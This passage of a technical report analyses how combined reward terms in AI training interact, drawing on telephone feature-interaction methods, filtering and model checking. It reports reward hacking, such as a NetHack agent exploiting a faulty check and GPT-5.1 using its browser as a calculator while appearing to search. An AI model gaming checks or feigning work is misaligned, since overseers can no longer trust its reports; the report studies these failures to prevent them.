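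The message reward trained the agent to survive, fight and explore, which gave it the competence it had lacked. It may also have led the agent towards the trick more directly. Its highest-scoring messages included several about killing monsters and two that offered the agent a corpse to eat. Killing a monster and eating its corpse are the two steps that start the hallucination, though Klissarov and colleagues do not draw this connection.

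In the last row, the agent did not exploit the faulty check, although it was still in place. The new prompt meant nearly the same thing as the old one, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. These changes altered Llama 2's preferences enough to lead the agent to a different solution. A reviewer could not have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead to cheating.

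#### Was each reward sound alone?

If the task reward is meant to get the agent to the oracle, then it failed by itself, and the formal test does not apply. If it is meant only to keep the agent from fooling the check, then both rewards passed alone and their sum failed, which makes the case a true interaction. But this second standard is very low, because an agent that can do almost nothing will rarely fool the check.

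The message reward is more likely to have been sound. On a different task, where the goal was to maximize the game score, agents trained on the score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games because doing so earned points. Agents trained on the message reward killed theirs in 33.4% of games but still scored higher. They also lived longer and gained more experience, much as a careful human player would.

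A test with a weak policy is therefore poor evidence that a reward term is sound. The NetHack agent had to learn to play from nothing, so the faulty check looked harmless until training with a second reward gave the agent enough skill to exploit it. A modern language model has many skills before this kind of training begins, so it may find such a flaw without another term. The failure would then be recognizable as the result of a bad check.

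### A search agent with five reward terms

The third case is the weighted sum from *What Broke & Why* that paid for grounding whether or not the answer was correct. Verma was training a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A reward for correctness alone had led to a plateau, so Verma combined five terms:

- correctness, measured by F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer
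- grounding, a reward for answers whose words appear in the retrieved documents
- cost, a penalty for each search
- redundancy, a penalty for repeating similar searches
- action validity, a penalty for search commands that the program could not read

The agent improved at first, but then its training score and accuracy diverged. Verma measured accuracy by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, on questions not used in training.

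| Training step | Training score | Exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers growing until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit doubled |

Verma attributes the loss of accuracy to that flaw, because earning points for grounding and avoiding penalties was easier for the agent than being right.

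Such a reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a second search would raise the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. With a weight of 1 on correctness, that adds 0.10 to the average reward. If the search also incurs 0.15 in penalties, an agent that skips it gains 0.05 in average reward and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. Each penalty is reasonable because it discourages endless searching, but the agent avoids the penalties on every question, including those it now gets wrong.

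This explanation fits the timeline better than Verma's own claim that the agent learned to search a lot and look busy. At step 1,000, the agent was making only about one search per question. Some questions required combining facts from several documents, which one search often cannot supply.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The drop in accuracy and the later collapse are separate events, and the collapse is weaker evidence about the combination of terms. Verma doubled the length limit to test whether truncated answers had caused the collapse. When it happened again, Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause. The experiment does rule out a limit that was only slightly too short. But answers that keep getting longer will eventually reach any limit, and the second collapse came only 114 steps later in training than the first. The run on correctness alone had also collapsed,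 so this kind of failure does not require a sum of terms.

Verma's later comparison supports the same conclusion. In experiments that changed one part of the final design at a time, the agent with the plain sum did not collapse, but its performance was worse and declined. The final design included a separate method for keeping the model's outputs varied, which may have prevented a collapse. The evidence that the plain sum reduces accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes collapse.

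Even the evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from one practitioner's account and few training runs. Verma estimates that establishing a difference of 5 percentage points between two designs takes about 16 runs of each. The measurements were also unstable, since two evaluations of the same later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma reports the discrepancy but had not resolved it. This gap of 7.7 points is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the fall is convincing only if Verma measured both figures in the same way.

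A rising reward with falling accuracy doesn't prove that several reward terms are involved. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern with a single faulty verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers. The researchers varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. With 10% wrong, acceptance and correctness rose together for as long as the researchers recorded them. With 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while acceptance kept rising. With 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

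*VeriGate* (2026) gives another example with a single reward term. The researchers trained one model on scores that a second model assigned to the first model's reasoning steps. The scores rose rapidly, but the share of correct final answers hardly changed. Verma's grounding score could have been exploitable in the same way, with or without the other four terms.

#### Was each term sound alone?

None of the five reward terms was adequate on its own. Correctness alone had already failed. An agent trained only on the cost penalty would do best by never searching, and one trained only on grounding could satisfy it by copying any sentence it had retrieved. Nobody would use terms like cost and grounding alone, because they are meant to modify the pursuit of correct answers.

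Adding each term to correctness separately would test whether it does its job. Verma instead tried removing terms from the full reward one at a time, but the results were incomplete, so it is still unknown which terms did the damage. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

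Verma fixed this by counting the four extra terms only to the extent that the answer was correct. *LexiHorizon* (2026) takes the same precaution with its search agent, which earns a bonus for searching more only if its answer receives some credit for accuracy. Its designers reasoned that an unconditional bonus would encourage needless searches. This bonus pushes the agent in the opposite direction from Verma's penalty, so the danger common to both is a reward term that applies whether or not the answer is right.

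GPT-5.1, a commercial model, may have gone wrong for a similar reason. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and says the behaviour made up most of the model's deception after release. OpenAI has since tested for it, and the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reports that model's safety evaluations, lists a check named "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The published details do not show how the faulty reward combined with others, so the case is evidence that rewarding the appearance of work is risky, but not that two reward terms conflicted.

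### A reward for one personality

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain the complaints and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

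OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One choice, "Nerdy", was supposed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing those words. Its designers had wanted to encourage playful language and had unknowingly given extra reward to metaphors about creatures.

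This explains the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. Training applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one condition to the other. The evidence is that parallel rise, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. Still, the audit identified a reward that favoured the words, and a general fashion for goblins would not explain why so many appeared under one personality.

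#### How the habit spread

A telephone exchange applies call forwarding only to customers who have it, because the program checks whose line is ringing before it runs the feature. A condition on a reward term only determines which answers receive the score, not how the model generalizes from them. The model may learn to mention goblins only when asked to be nerdy, or to mention them in any context. Both behaviours earn the same reward in the Nerdy condition, so unless another term penalizes goblins elsewhere, the reward doesn't favour the narrower behaviour.

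The habit could also pass from one model to the next without any reward, because OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as examples for later training. When the company searched the example data for GPT-5.5, it found many answers that mentioned goblins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

As a result, the effect continued after OpenAI removed its source, whereas the effects of call forwarding end when a telephone company switches it off. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage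 these mentions.

#### Why this is not a conflict between two terms

The Nerdy reward was faulty in its own domain because it was meant to encourage a playful style but rewarded one narrow kind of playfulness too heavily. The case therefore fails the first condition of the formal test, even before a second term is added. OpenAI's explanation does not depend on a second term either, since it requires only a reward that favoured goblins and a model that generalized. By contrast, the thumbs signal in the GPT-4o case did harm by outweighing a restraint, and the faulty check in NetHack did harm only after another reward had taught the agent to play.

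The case also differs from the scope errors described earlier, in which a reward covers only some of the situations that matter. Designers meant the Nerdy reward to cover only some situations, but it also influenced behavior in situations where it did not apply. This limits how far designers can rely on scoping to keep reward terms separate.

To a user, the failure resembles a feature interaction. An optional personality changed the default service for people who had never selected it, which meets Zave's broad definition. A product reviewer should therefore treat it as an interaction between personalities, but a reward reviewer should treat it as one bad term, because looking for a second term that conflicts with it would waste time.

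### Four mechanisms

Requiring every term to be sound alone is a poor way to decide which failures deserve attention. It would exclude Verma's reward, whose extra terms make no sense by themselves, and the NetHack check would misleadingly pass if the tester used a weak agent. A more practical test is whether each term still serves its intended purpose when the designer adds it to the rest of the reward and trains a capable model.

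The failures happened in four different ways, and a different experiment would reveal each one.

| Mechanism | How it causes a failure | An experiment that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution (GPT-4o) | Several additions push in the same direction until they outweigh the term that restrained them | Leave out one addition at a time and measure the behaviour that the older term restrained |
| Supplied capability (NetHack) | One reward teaches a skill that the policy uses to exploit a flaw in another | Test the suspect term on a policy that already has the skill |
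| Independent payout (Verma's search agent) | Secondary terms pay the same for wrong answers as for right ones | Score wrong answers that satisfy every secondary term |
| Leakage (goblins) | Behaviour rewarded in one condition appears in others | Measure the behaviour where the term never applies |

The mechanisms also respond differently to a change of weights, which is usually the first fix a designer tries. Raising the weight of the primary term can fix dilution. In the example with three new terms, a weight of 1.3 would make the honest reply score higher again, by 0.65 to 0.60. Raising the weight would help less with independent payout. Doubling the weight on correctness would make the second search worthwhile, since its benefit would rise to 0.20 and exceed the penalty of 0.15, but the agent would still skip any search that improved its chances by less than 7.5 percentage points.

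Putting more weight on the task reward could make a supplied-capability failure worse, because it increases the reward for fooling the check, so the designer has to repair the check instead. In the leakage case, lowering the weight on the personality reward would probably reduce the goblins everywhere, but it would also weaken the playful style that the reward was meant to produce.

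## Listing which terms may conflict before training

A designer can find out how reward terms behave together by training a model on each combination, but adding terms soon produces too many combinations to try. A reward with n terms has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Terms | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

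A designer can think through every pair and every group of three among five reward terms in an afternoon, but twenty terms make 190 pairs, too many to test each with its own training run. Telephone engineers had the same problem with combinations of telephone features. They usually handled it by filtering, a quick first pass that selects which combinations to analyze in detail.

### Filtering in telephone networks

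By 2002, according to Calder and colleagues, there were too many possible call scenarios for manual inspection or simple testing. More rigorous methods such as model checking, which explores the states of a formal model, often could not finish because there were too many states. Research groups agreed on little, but most appeared to prefer filtering as a framework. Many had accepted that automated tools could only point engineers to places to look.

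Eight European telephone operators tried to make this routine in P509, a two-year joint project that began in 1995. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) lists the project's four steps. Engineers first update the description of each service and decide which services to analyse, then filter the combinations quickly, examine the remaining ones in detail, and solve the problems they find. *Comprehensive approach to service interaction handling* (Kimbler, Capellmann and Velthuijsen, 1998) explains that the project also moved this work from the people who create services to those who integrate them. The project's case study included no running services, so it is weak evidence of how the process would perform in a real network.

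A filter needs only a short description of each feature. Kuisch, Janmaat and colleagues (1993), in *A practical approach to service interactions*, filled in a template for each one and marked two features as a potential interaction if they controlled overlapping parts of a call or if there was a data dependency between them. Kolberg and Magill's descriptions are even shorter. They record who triggers a service and how it changes the connection:

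Call forwarding when busy, triggered by B: (A, B) → (A, C)

Originating call screening, triggered by A: (A, B) → (A, announcement)

The first line means that A calls B and reaches C instead. A program then swaps the letters in one description to cover the different roles the same people could play. One version of the screening line is (A, C) → (A, announcement). It starts from the connection that forwarding produces, so the program marks the pair. This is the conflict from the beginning of the report, in which a forwarded call bypasses A's screening. The program finds it without a list of the numbers A has blocked.

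Kolberg and Magill wrote six such rules, including one for services that respond to the same event and one for diversions that send a call in a loop. They applied them to 12 common services, which make 66 pairs and, counting the different roles, 1,026 call configurations. The rules marked 95 configurations, just over 9%, and they found no interactions among the rest. Missed interactions matter more than false alarms, because nobody will look again at a combination that the rules have discarded. But they tested the rules only on pairs of well-known services with well-known interactions.

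Engineers can record the results in an interaction table, which has the features along both sides and a cell for each pair. Calder and colleagues list a study of pan-European services in which Kimbler, Kuisch and Muller used interaction tables on an industrial scale, while engineers were still settling the requirements. Others proposed putting tables into the network, where a supervising program would look up two features before letting the second start. Such tables are laborious to maintain by hand, since adding a twenty-first feature means filling in 20 new cells. Kolberg and Magill avoid this by having engineers describe each service once and letting a program compare the pairs.

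### Four steps for a reward

A designer can adapt the method to reward terms as follows:

1. Write down the intent of each term, and what has to be true of the setting for its score to measure that intent.
2. Record what the term reads and which behaviour it pushes on, including behaviour it was not meant to affect.
3. Mark pairs that push on the same behaviour, and pairs in which one term reads something that the other changes.
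4. Rank the marked pairs for closer study.

The table below applies this method to Verma's search agent as a trial. Its entries are reconstructed from the descriptions of the agent's five reward terms, and the last column covers one behaviour, the number of searches.

| Term | Intent | Assumption | Reads | Effect on searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Answers are right | Sharing words with the reference answer means being right | Answer, reference answer | More, where another search would help |
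| Grounding | Answers rest on the documents | Shared words show support | Answer, retrieved documents | At least one |
| Cost | No wasted searches | The agent searches more than it needs to | Number of searches | Fewer |
| Redundancy | Each search adds something | Similar searches find the same documents | Text of the searches | Fewer |
| Action validity | The program can read every command | The agent will go on searching | Search commands | Fewer, since each command risks a penalty |

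All five terms affect the number of searches, so the third step marks all ten pairs and saves no work. The ranking is more useful. Correctness is the main reason to run a second search, and three penalties discourage running one. The designer should therefore estimate how much a second search adds to the correctness score and compare that gain with the penalties, which were larger in the earlier example.

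Adding up a column also catches some failures that a list of pairs would miss. In the invented example for GPT-4o, the flattering reply came out ahead only when all three new terms were combined. A designer who had listed every term that pushes towards flattery could have found this by adding up their effects once, without testing each group of terms.

Opposite effects on an important behaviour are a good reason to rank a pair of terms near the top, especially if the weights are large. Other good reasons are a term that rewards wrong answers as much as right ones, or an assumption that a new environment is likely to break. The cost and redundancy terms push in the same direction, so they would rank lower as a pair, but they would still count towards the column.

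The table should also have rows for requirements on the whole system. ETSI's *Intelligent Network (IN); Service and service feature interaction* (1995), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, distinguishes technical interactions, in which a service malfunctions, from policy interactions, in which every service works but a customer or an operator finds the result unacceptable. The confident half-truth in the medicine example is closer to the second kind. A row for the requirement "the assistant misleads nobody", which no reward term supports, might have exposed the half-truth.

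Such a table is much easier to fill in after a failure than before one. The "pushes on" entries are predictions about training, and some will be wrong or missing. For example, no designer would have written "mentions goblins" beside the reward for the Nerdy personality. *Formal Criteria for Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems* (Bredereke, 1995) develops criteria that every interaction between telephone features must meet, so that a mechanical check could find all the critical spots for people to analyse. That guarantee depends on a formal definition of a feature, and a reward table has nothing equivalent. The designer should also test a few randomly chosen unmarked pairs to get some idea of how much the table misses.

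### When nearly everything is connected

A filter that marks nearly everything is of little use, and the vehicle study by Vogelsang and Fuhrmann at first seems to show that this filter would do so. They examined the driving dynamics and driver assistance software of a future BMW SUV. The software had 94 features that a driver would recognize, built from 325 smaller functions. They counted a dependency wherever a function in one feature sent data to a function in another. A simple program extracted all the dependencies in about three seconds.

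The count came to 1,451 dependencies among the car's 94 features. Of these features, 81 depended on at least one other, and only nine had no connection to any other. Half of the features influenced at least 11 others, and one influenced 53. The true figures may be higher, because the count left out cases where features merely shared a function or affected each other through the car's surroundings.

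The developers were unaware of many of these connections. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann showed a sample of 100 to four experts, each responsible for part of the system. The experts had known about 42, so a table drawn up from memory would have left out more than half of the sample. On inspection, they found a plausible reason for 48 of the other 58. One expert explained that developers do not document dependencies between features that are known to work together.

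That is a good reason to extract as much of a reward table as possible from the code. A program can list each grader's inputs, but people still have to judge what a model will learn from that grader.

The figure of 85% also makes filtering look less useful than it is, because it counts features, while a filter works on pairs. The 94 features make 4,371 pairs, and the 1,451 one-way dependencies connect at most a third of them. A filter could set aside the other two thirds, even in this tightly connected system.

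Reward terms are harder to filter this way because they all adjust the same model, which connects every pair. A designer can narrow the list by asking on which kinds of prompt one term would favour an answer that another penalizes. Kolberg and Magill's filter is similarly specific, since it marks particular call configurations and not just pairs of services. For the search agent, "correctness and cost, on questions that need facts from several documents" is a more useful entry than "correctness and cost" because the two terms conflict very little on simple questions, and the longer entry identifies which questions to test.

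### Measuring disagreement between terms

Once a model exists, the designer can check these predictions against its answers without a training run. The model gives several answers to each prompt, and the designer scores each answer on every term, then calculates two figures for each pair of terms. The correlation runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. The conflict rate is the share of answers that score above the average for their prompt on one term and below it on the other.

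In the medicine example, these figures would show the conflict clearly if the samples consisted of options A and B. One option scores higher for correctness and the other for approval, so the correlation would be −1 and the conflict rate 100%.

In *From Competition to Synergy*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured how often two reward terms conflicted for a model that puts a particular subject, such as someone's cat, into a new scene. One term scored how closely the subject resembled the reference picture. The other scored how well the image followed the written prompt and how appealing it was overall. In 300 groups of 12 images, about 50.2% of the images had conflicting scores, which the researchers took as evidence of a pervasive conflict.

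But two unrelated terms would give almost the same figure. If the scores follow a normal distribution and have correlation ρ, the expected conflict rate is:

conflict rate = arccos(ρ) / π

This gives a conflict rate of 33% for a correlation of 0.5, 50% for a correlation of 0, and 67% for a correlation of −0.5. A rate of 50.2% is therefore about what one would expect from two uncorrelated terms. Designers should compare a conflict rate with 50%, not zero.

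The training results are better evidence of a conflict. When Huang and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight, the score for resemblance rose from 0.760 to 0.861, but the score for following the prompt fell from 7.87 to 4.12. The model had learned to reproduce the subject and ignore the request. When the prompt term had 1.5 times the weight of the resemblance term, the scores were 0.801 and 7.56. Two terms that looked unrelated in the samples could still conflict seriously when the model was heavily optimized for their sum.

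### Covariance and the decomposition theorem

A theorem in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) connects such measurements to training. It compares two ways of using several terms. Joint training adds up the scores and then calculates each answer's advantage from the total. Decomposed training calculates an advantage for each term separately and combines those. The theorem limits how much composite reward the designer can lose by choosing the decomposed method:

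loss ≤ [K(K − 1) / 2G] × Σ wⱼwₖ |Cov(rⱼ, rₖ)| + [(K − 1) / G] × σ²

K is the number of terms, G is the number of answers in each group, and the sum covers every pair of terms. The last part, σ², reflects how much an answer's advantage changes when the scores are normalized separately.

Cov stands for covariance, which is correlation before adjusting for the spread of the scores. To calculate it, one multiplies each answer's differences from the average on the two terms, then averages the products. If half of the answers score 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and the other half score the reverse, every answer is 0.5 above average on one term and 0.5 below on the other. Every product is therefore −0.25, and so is the covariance. With two terms of weight 1 and groups of eight answers, this pair adds 0.25/8, or about 0.03, to the limit.

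The theorem does little to show which terms are safe to combine. It limits only the loss of composite reward, so if the composite reward ranks a flattering answer above a correct one, a small loss only means that both methods will teach flattery about equally well. The formula also ignores the sign of the covariance, so strong agreement between two terms raises the limit as much as strong conflict does.

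Adams and colleagues offer practical advice that depends on the sign. They define "alignment" as the weighted covariances divided by the variance of the total reward, and say that decomposing the reward does little harm when alignment exceeds 0.3. But with two terms, alignment as they define it cannot exceed 0.25. It reaches that maximum when the terms are identical, because their covariance then equals the variance of each term, and their total has four times that variance. Yet the paper reports an alignment of 0.71 for a reward with two terms, and simulations at up to 0.9. The experiments must have measured something other than the quantity in the definition, so designers should not rely on the threshold.

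Covariance also depends on the policy that produced the answers, and that policy changes during training. The reported alignment rose from 0.05 to 0.71 over ten passes through the training data. The conflict rates in *GD²PO* also shifted during training, so measuring once before training is not enough.

A term that gives every sampled answer the same score has zero covariance with every other term. The NetHack agent's task reward was always zero early in training, so checking its covariance then would have shown no sign of a conflict. Designers should list constant terms separately as untested, because zero covariance here doesn't mean the terms are independent.

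### Why a low correlation is not enough

Even a term whose score varies widely can look harmless until the setting changes. Suppose a reward scores answers for correctness and brevity, and the designer samples answers to easy questions, where a right answer can be short or long. If the model later gets hard questions, where every right answer is long and every wrong one is short, the two terms will conflict.

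| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Share on easy questions | Share on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Right and long | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| **Correlation between the terms** | | | **0** | **−1** |
| **Conflict rate** | | | **50%** | **100%** |

The graders score each kind of answer as before, and only the answers available to the model have changed. On easy questions, a short, correct answer scores highest with any positive weights, so the designer has no reason to think hard about them. On hard questions, the model can't give a short, correct answer, so the weights determine which answer scores highest. If the weights are equal, a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one tie at 1.

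Mixing easy and hard questions can hide the problem. If 10% of the sampled questions are hard, the correlation over the whole sample is only −0.1 and the conflict rate is 55%, which few designers would find alarming. Calculating the figures separately for each kind of question would reveal the correlation of −1 on hard questions, but only if the designer included hard questions in the sample. The designer can use the assumptions from the first step to find such questions. For example, a designer could have written "a right answer can be short" beside the brevity term, and could then look for questions where that assumption fails.

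## Checking combinations in a formal model

A table of possible conflicts shows the designer which pairs to check. To check a pair, software engineers can build a formal model, which describes the system in logic or as a machine with a definite set of states, and have a program search it for failures. If the search covers every state and finds no failures, the engineers have proved that the combination meets its stated intents, which no number of test calls can prove. But the proof holds only for the model, so its value depends on what the engineers included in the model.

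### Three ways to define a conflict

Calder and colleagues sort the formal work on telephone features into three approaches, which differ in what the engineer has to write down.

In the first approach, the engineer writes only properties, which state each feature's intent as a logical formula, and a program checks whether they can all be true together. For example, the formulas for call waiting and call forwarding when busy contradict each other when a second call arrives. This check needs no model of the exchange, but it finds only conflicts between the stated intents.

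In the second approach, the engineer describes only behaviour, usually as state machines. The program checks for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, where nothing can proceed, or non-determinism, where one event can lead to two different states. Here the event "second call" could lead from "busy" to either "waiting" or "forwarded". Calder and colleagues suggest that this approach may be better at finding interactions nobody predicted, because the signs of trouble are the same for all features. But it can miss failures that show none of these signs. For example, a forwarded call that gets around A's screening connects normally.

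In the third approach, the engineer models the behaviour of the combined features and checks it against the intent of each one. This is the formal test from the beginning of the report. Engineers usually run it with a model checker, a program that explores the states the model can reach.

### One check, step by step

In *Feature-Aware Verification*, Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011) applied the third approach to an e-mail program. The base program has one function for incoming messages and another for outgoing ones. The Encrypt feature encrypts an outgoing message if the program has the recipient's public key, Decrypt decrypts incoming messages, and Forward sends incoming messages on to another address.

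The researchers wrote a separate specification for each feature. The one for Encrypt requires that a message that arrives encrypted never leaves as plain text. They expressed it as a small observer that notes whether each incoming message is encrypted, then reports an error if a message with that note leaves unencrypted. The observer does not refer to Forward at all. The model checker searched the combined program for any route to the error and found one:

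1. An encrypted message arrives, and the observer notes this.
2. The program decrypts the message.
3. Forward sends it on to a third computer.
4. The program has no public key for that computer, so the message leaves as plain text and the observer reports an error.

The result is useful to an engineer because it includes the whole sequence of events leading to the failure. It also shows that a specification written with one feature in mind can expose a conflict with another.

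The e-mail program had 40 valid combinations of features, and Apel and colleagues found all ten interactions on their list. Nine came from earlier work by Robert Hall, whose analysis they had also used to write the specifications. In the tenth, which was new, the program could forward an encrypted message to someone unable to decrypt it. So the experiment is good evidence that the method can find known interactions automatically, but it gives only one example of the method finding an unknown interaction.

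Apel and colleagues also built a single program with an on/off switch for each feature, so that the model checker could consider all valid settings without checking each combination separately. This proved the absence of an interaction about ten times faster than checking the combinations separately. When an interaction was present, checking separate programs until one failed was 10 to 100 times faster than checking the single program.

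### Proofs that a new feature undoes

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never invalidates a conclusion that already follows from the others. Features break this property because a new feature nearly always changes the original service. Calder and colleagues see this as a central difficulty for formal methods.

*Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) models each feature as a state machine stacked on top of the basic telephone service. When the basic service finds the line busy, it signals that it is about to reject the call. Call waiting intercepts this signal and substitutes a different step. A proof that the basic service rejects every call to a busy line would still be correct for that service alone, but it would not apply to the system with call waiting added.

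Non-monotonicity also produces false alarms. A description of call forwarding must include some ordinary telephone behaviour to make sense. If another feature changes that behaviour, a simple check will report a conflict even if call forwarding doesn't depend on the behaviour that changed. Hall therefore divided each description into a foreground, the behaviour that the feature is meant to provide, and a background, the ordinary service around it. A clash between one feature's foreground and another's background is often an intended effect of the new feature. According to Calder and colleagues, this distinction let Hall rule out many spurious interactions.

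### The record with telephone features

Researchers compared their tools in two contests. For the first, in 1998, entrants had five months to analyse ten telephone features and 16 days to analyse two more. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports six entries.

The winning team mainly used testing. Its tool randomly generated realistic sequences of telephone calls and checked the results against each feature's properties, running about a million test cases for each of 78 configurations. Du Bousquet (1999) reports in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* that the team found 83 interactions, 14 of which were invalid according to the judges' list, and missed 19 others.

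Most of these errors came from the properties, not from the search. The Teen Line feature blocked outgoing calls during homework hours unless someone entered a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not pay for any calls in those hours, so they reported a conflict when call forwarding added a charge. The judges did not count this as a requirement. The team also missed conflicts over what happens when someone hangs up. Hanging up ends a call under most features but not under call waiting. The written descriptions left this implicit, so the team never wrote a property about it.

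Afterwards the team tried a model checker on 12 pairs of features, starting with the simplest. It ran out of time or memory on four pairs. Testing had found 12 interactions among these pairs, but the model checker confirmed only six. The cause was state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains parts. If each telephone has 10 states and its feature has another 10, one telephone can be in 100 combined states and four telephones in 100 million.

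Du Bousquet concluded that testing suited the problem better than model checking, a judgement that partly reflects the workstation used, which had 128 megabytes of memory. When the model checker did finish, it gave a stronger result than testing because it covered every possible assignment of features to subscribers. But it once "proved" a false property because the team's description of the users had mistakenly excluded the behaviour that would have violated it.

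Organizers held the Second Feature Interaction Contest in 2000 and encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two. According to the call for entries, the judges would count how many features a tool could describe and how many valid interactions it found.

The main industrial success was at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith used the model checker SPIN on the software of Lucent's PathStar server. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes their system, which checked a significant part of the code that handled calls. The system kept a database of the features' requirements and the latest result for each. An engineer could start a new check from a web browser and receive a trace through the source code if a requirement failed. This is a practical answer to non-monotonicity because engineers can easily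 repeat proofs that a change may have undone.

Calder and colleagues treat PathStar as an exception. They counted roughly four publications on formal methods for every two on software engineering techniques and one on methods that work while the network is running. Yet they found few experiments, and most of those dealt with interactions that researchers already knew about. They thought it too simple to conclude that the field had failed, because the contests had turned up some unexpected interactions and formal work had greatly improved the understanding of the problem, above all by revealing non-monotonicity.

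Calder (1998) made similar criticisms earlier in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services*, adding that most analyses could handle only two features at a time. Calder recommended small models of critical or poorly understood parts instead of complete models of whole systems. Later work has only partly answered the criticism about known interactions. For example, the automatic method in *Modular Verification of Open Features Through Three-Valued Model Checking* detected the interactions Hall had found by hand in the same e-mail system.

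### A reward in a small model

Calder's advice suits rewards well, because a designer who cannot model a whole language model can still model one suspicious choice. The standard tool is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. With only a few states, a program can calculate the optimal policy exactly, so the designer can see what a composite reward favours without training anything.

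Suppose an assistant answers questions about customers' accounts. It starts without the customer's record and can either look it up or reply. Each look-up succeeds with probability p. A reply is always right if the assistant has the record, and right 60% of the time if it guesses. One reward term gives 1 point for a right reply, and another subtracts 0.1 for each look-up. The designer writes two intents in temporal logic, which adds signs for time to ordinary logic:

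φ₁ = G(reply → record found)

φ₂ = G(record found → no look-up)

G means "at every moment", so φ₁ forbids replies without the record and φ₂ forbids needless look-ups. A third requirement, F(reply), belongs to the whole system. F means "eventually", so the assistant must reply at some point.

Each term passes its own test when used alone. With only the points for right replies, the best policy keeps looking up the record until it finds it, because a reply is worth 1 with the record and 0.6 without it. This satisfies φ₁. With only the charge, the best policy never looks anything up, which satisfies φ₂.

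For the sum, let V be the expected future reward when the assistant has no record:

V = max(0.6, −0.1 + p + (1 − p)V)

The assistant can either guess or do a look-up, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward. A look-up leads to a reply worth 1 with probability p, and otherwise the assistant faces the same choice again. An assistant that keeps looking until it succeeds needs 1/p look-ups on average, so its average total reward is 1 − 0.1/p.

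| Chance that a look-up succeeds | Look up until found | Guess at once | Does the optimal policy satisfy φ₁? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | No |

Once the policy is fixed, what happens next depends only on chance, and a model checker can search the states that remain reachable. With p at 20%, it finds a failure after one step, in which the assistant replies without a record. φ₂ holds in all three rows, and the assistant eventually replies with probability 1.

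The calculation also gives the exact point at which the combination fails, p = 0.25. Designers who tested the reward with a fast, reliable database would not see the problem, because it appears only in a new environment where look-ups often fail. The problem shows up in the model because the designer made p a variable. If the designer had assumed that every database succeeds at least half the time, the check would have proved the reward sound, much as du Bousquet's team proved a false property.

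#### Limits of the small model

A model checker searches every state in the model, but people have to define those states and include whatever causes the failure. If a model of the NetHack agent had recorded only its position and its enemies, it would have had no state for hallucinating, and the faulty check on the oracle would have looked correct.

Language models also have far too many states to model directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model writes), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. The designer therefore has to group responses into a few kinds, such as "guesses" and "looks up the record". The proof then covers how the reward terms combine over those kinds, but not whether the graders score real responses correctly.

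Training rarely finds the exact optimum either. When p is 30%, guessing earns only 0.07 less than looking up, so a policy may well guess if its training stopped early or if it learned to guess in an easier setting. A more cautious designer would check every policy whose reward is within some margin of the best, though this requires a larger search.

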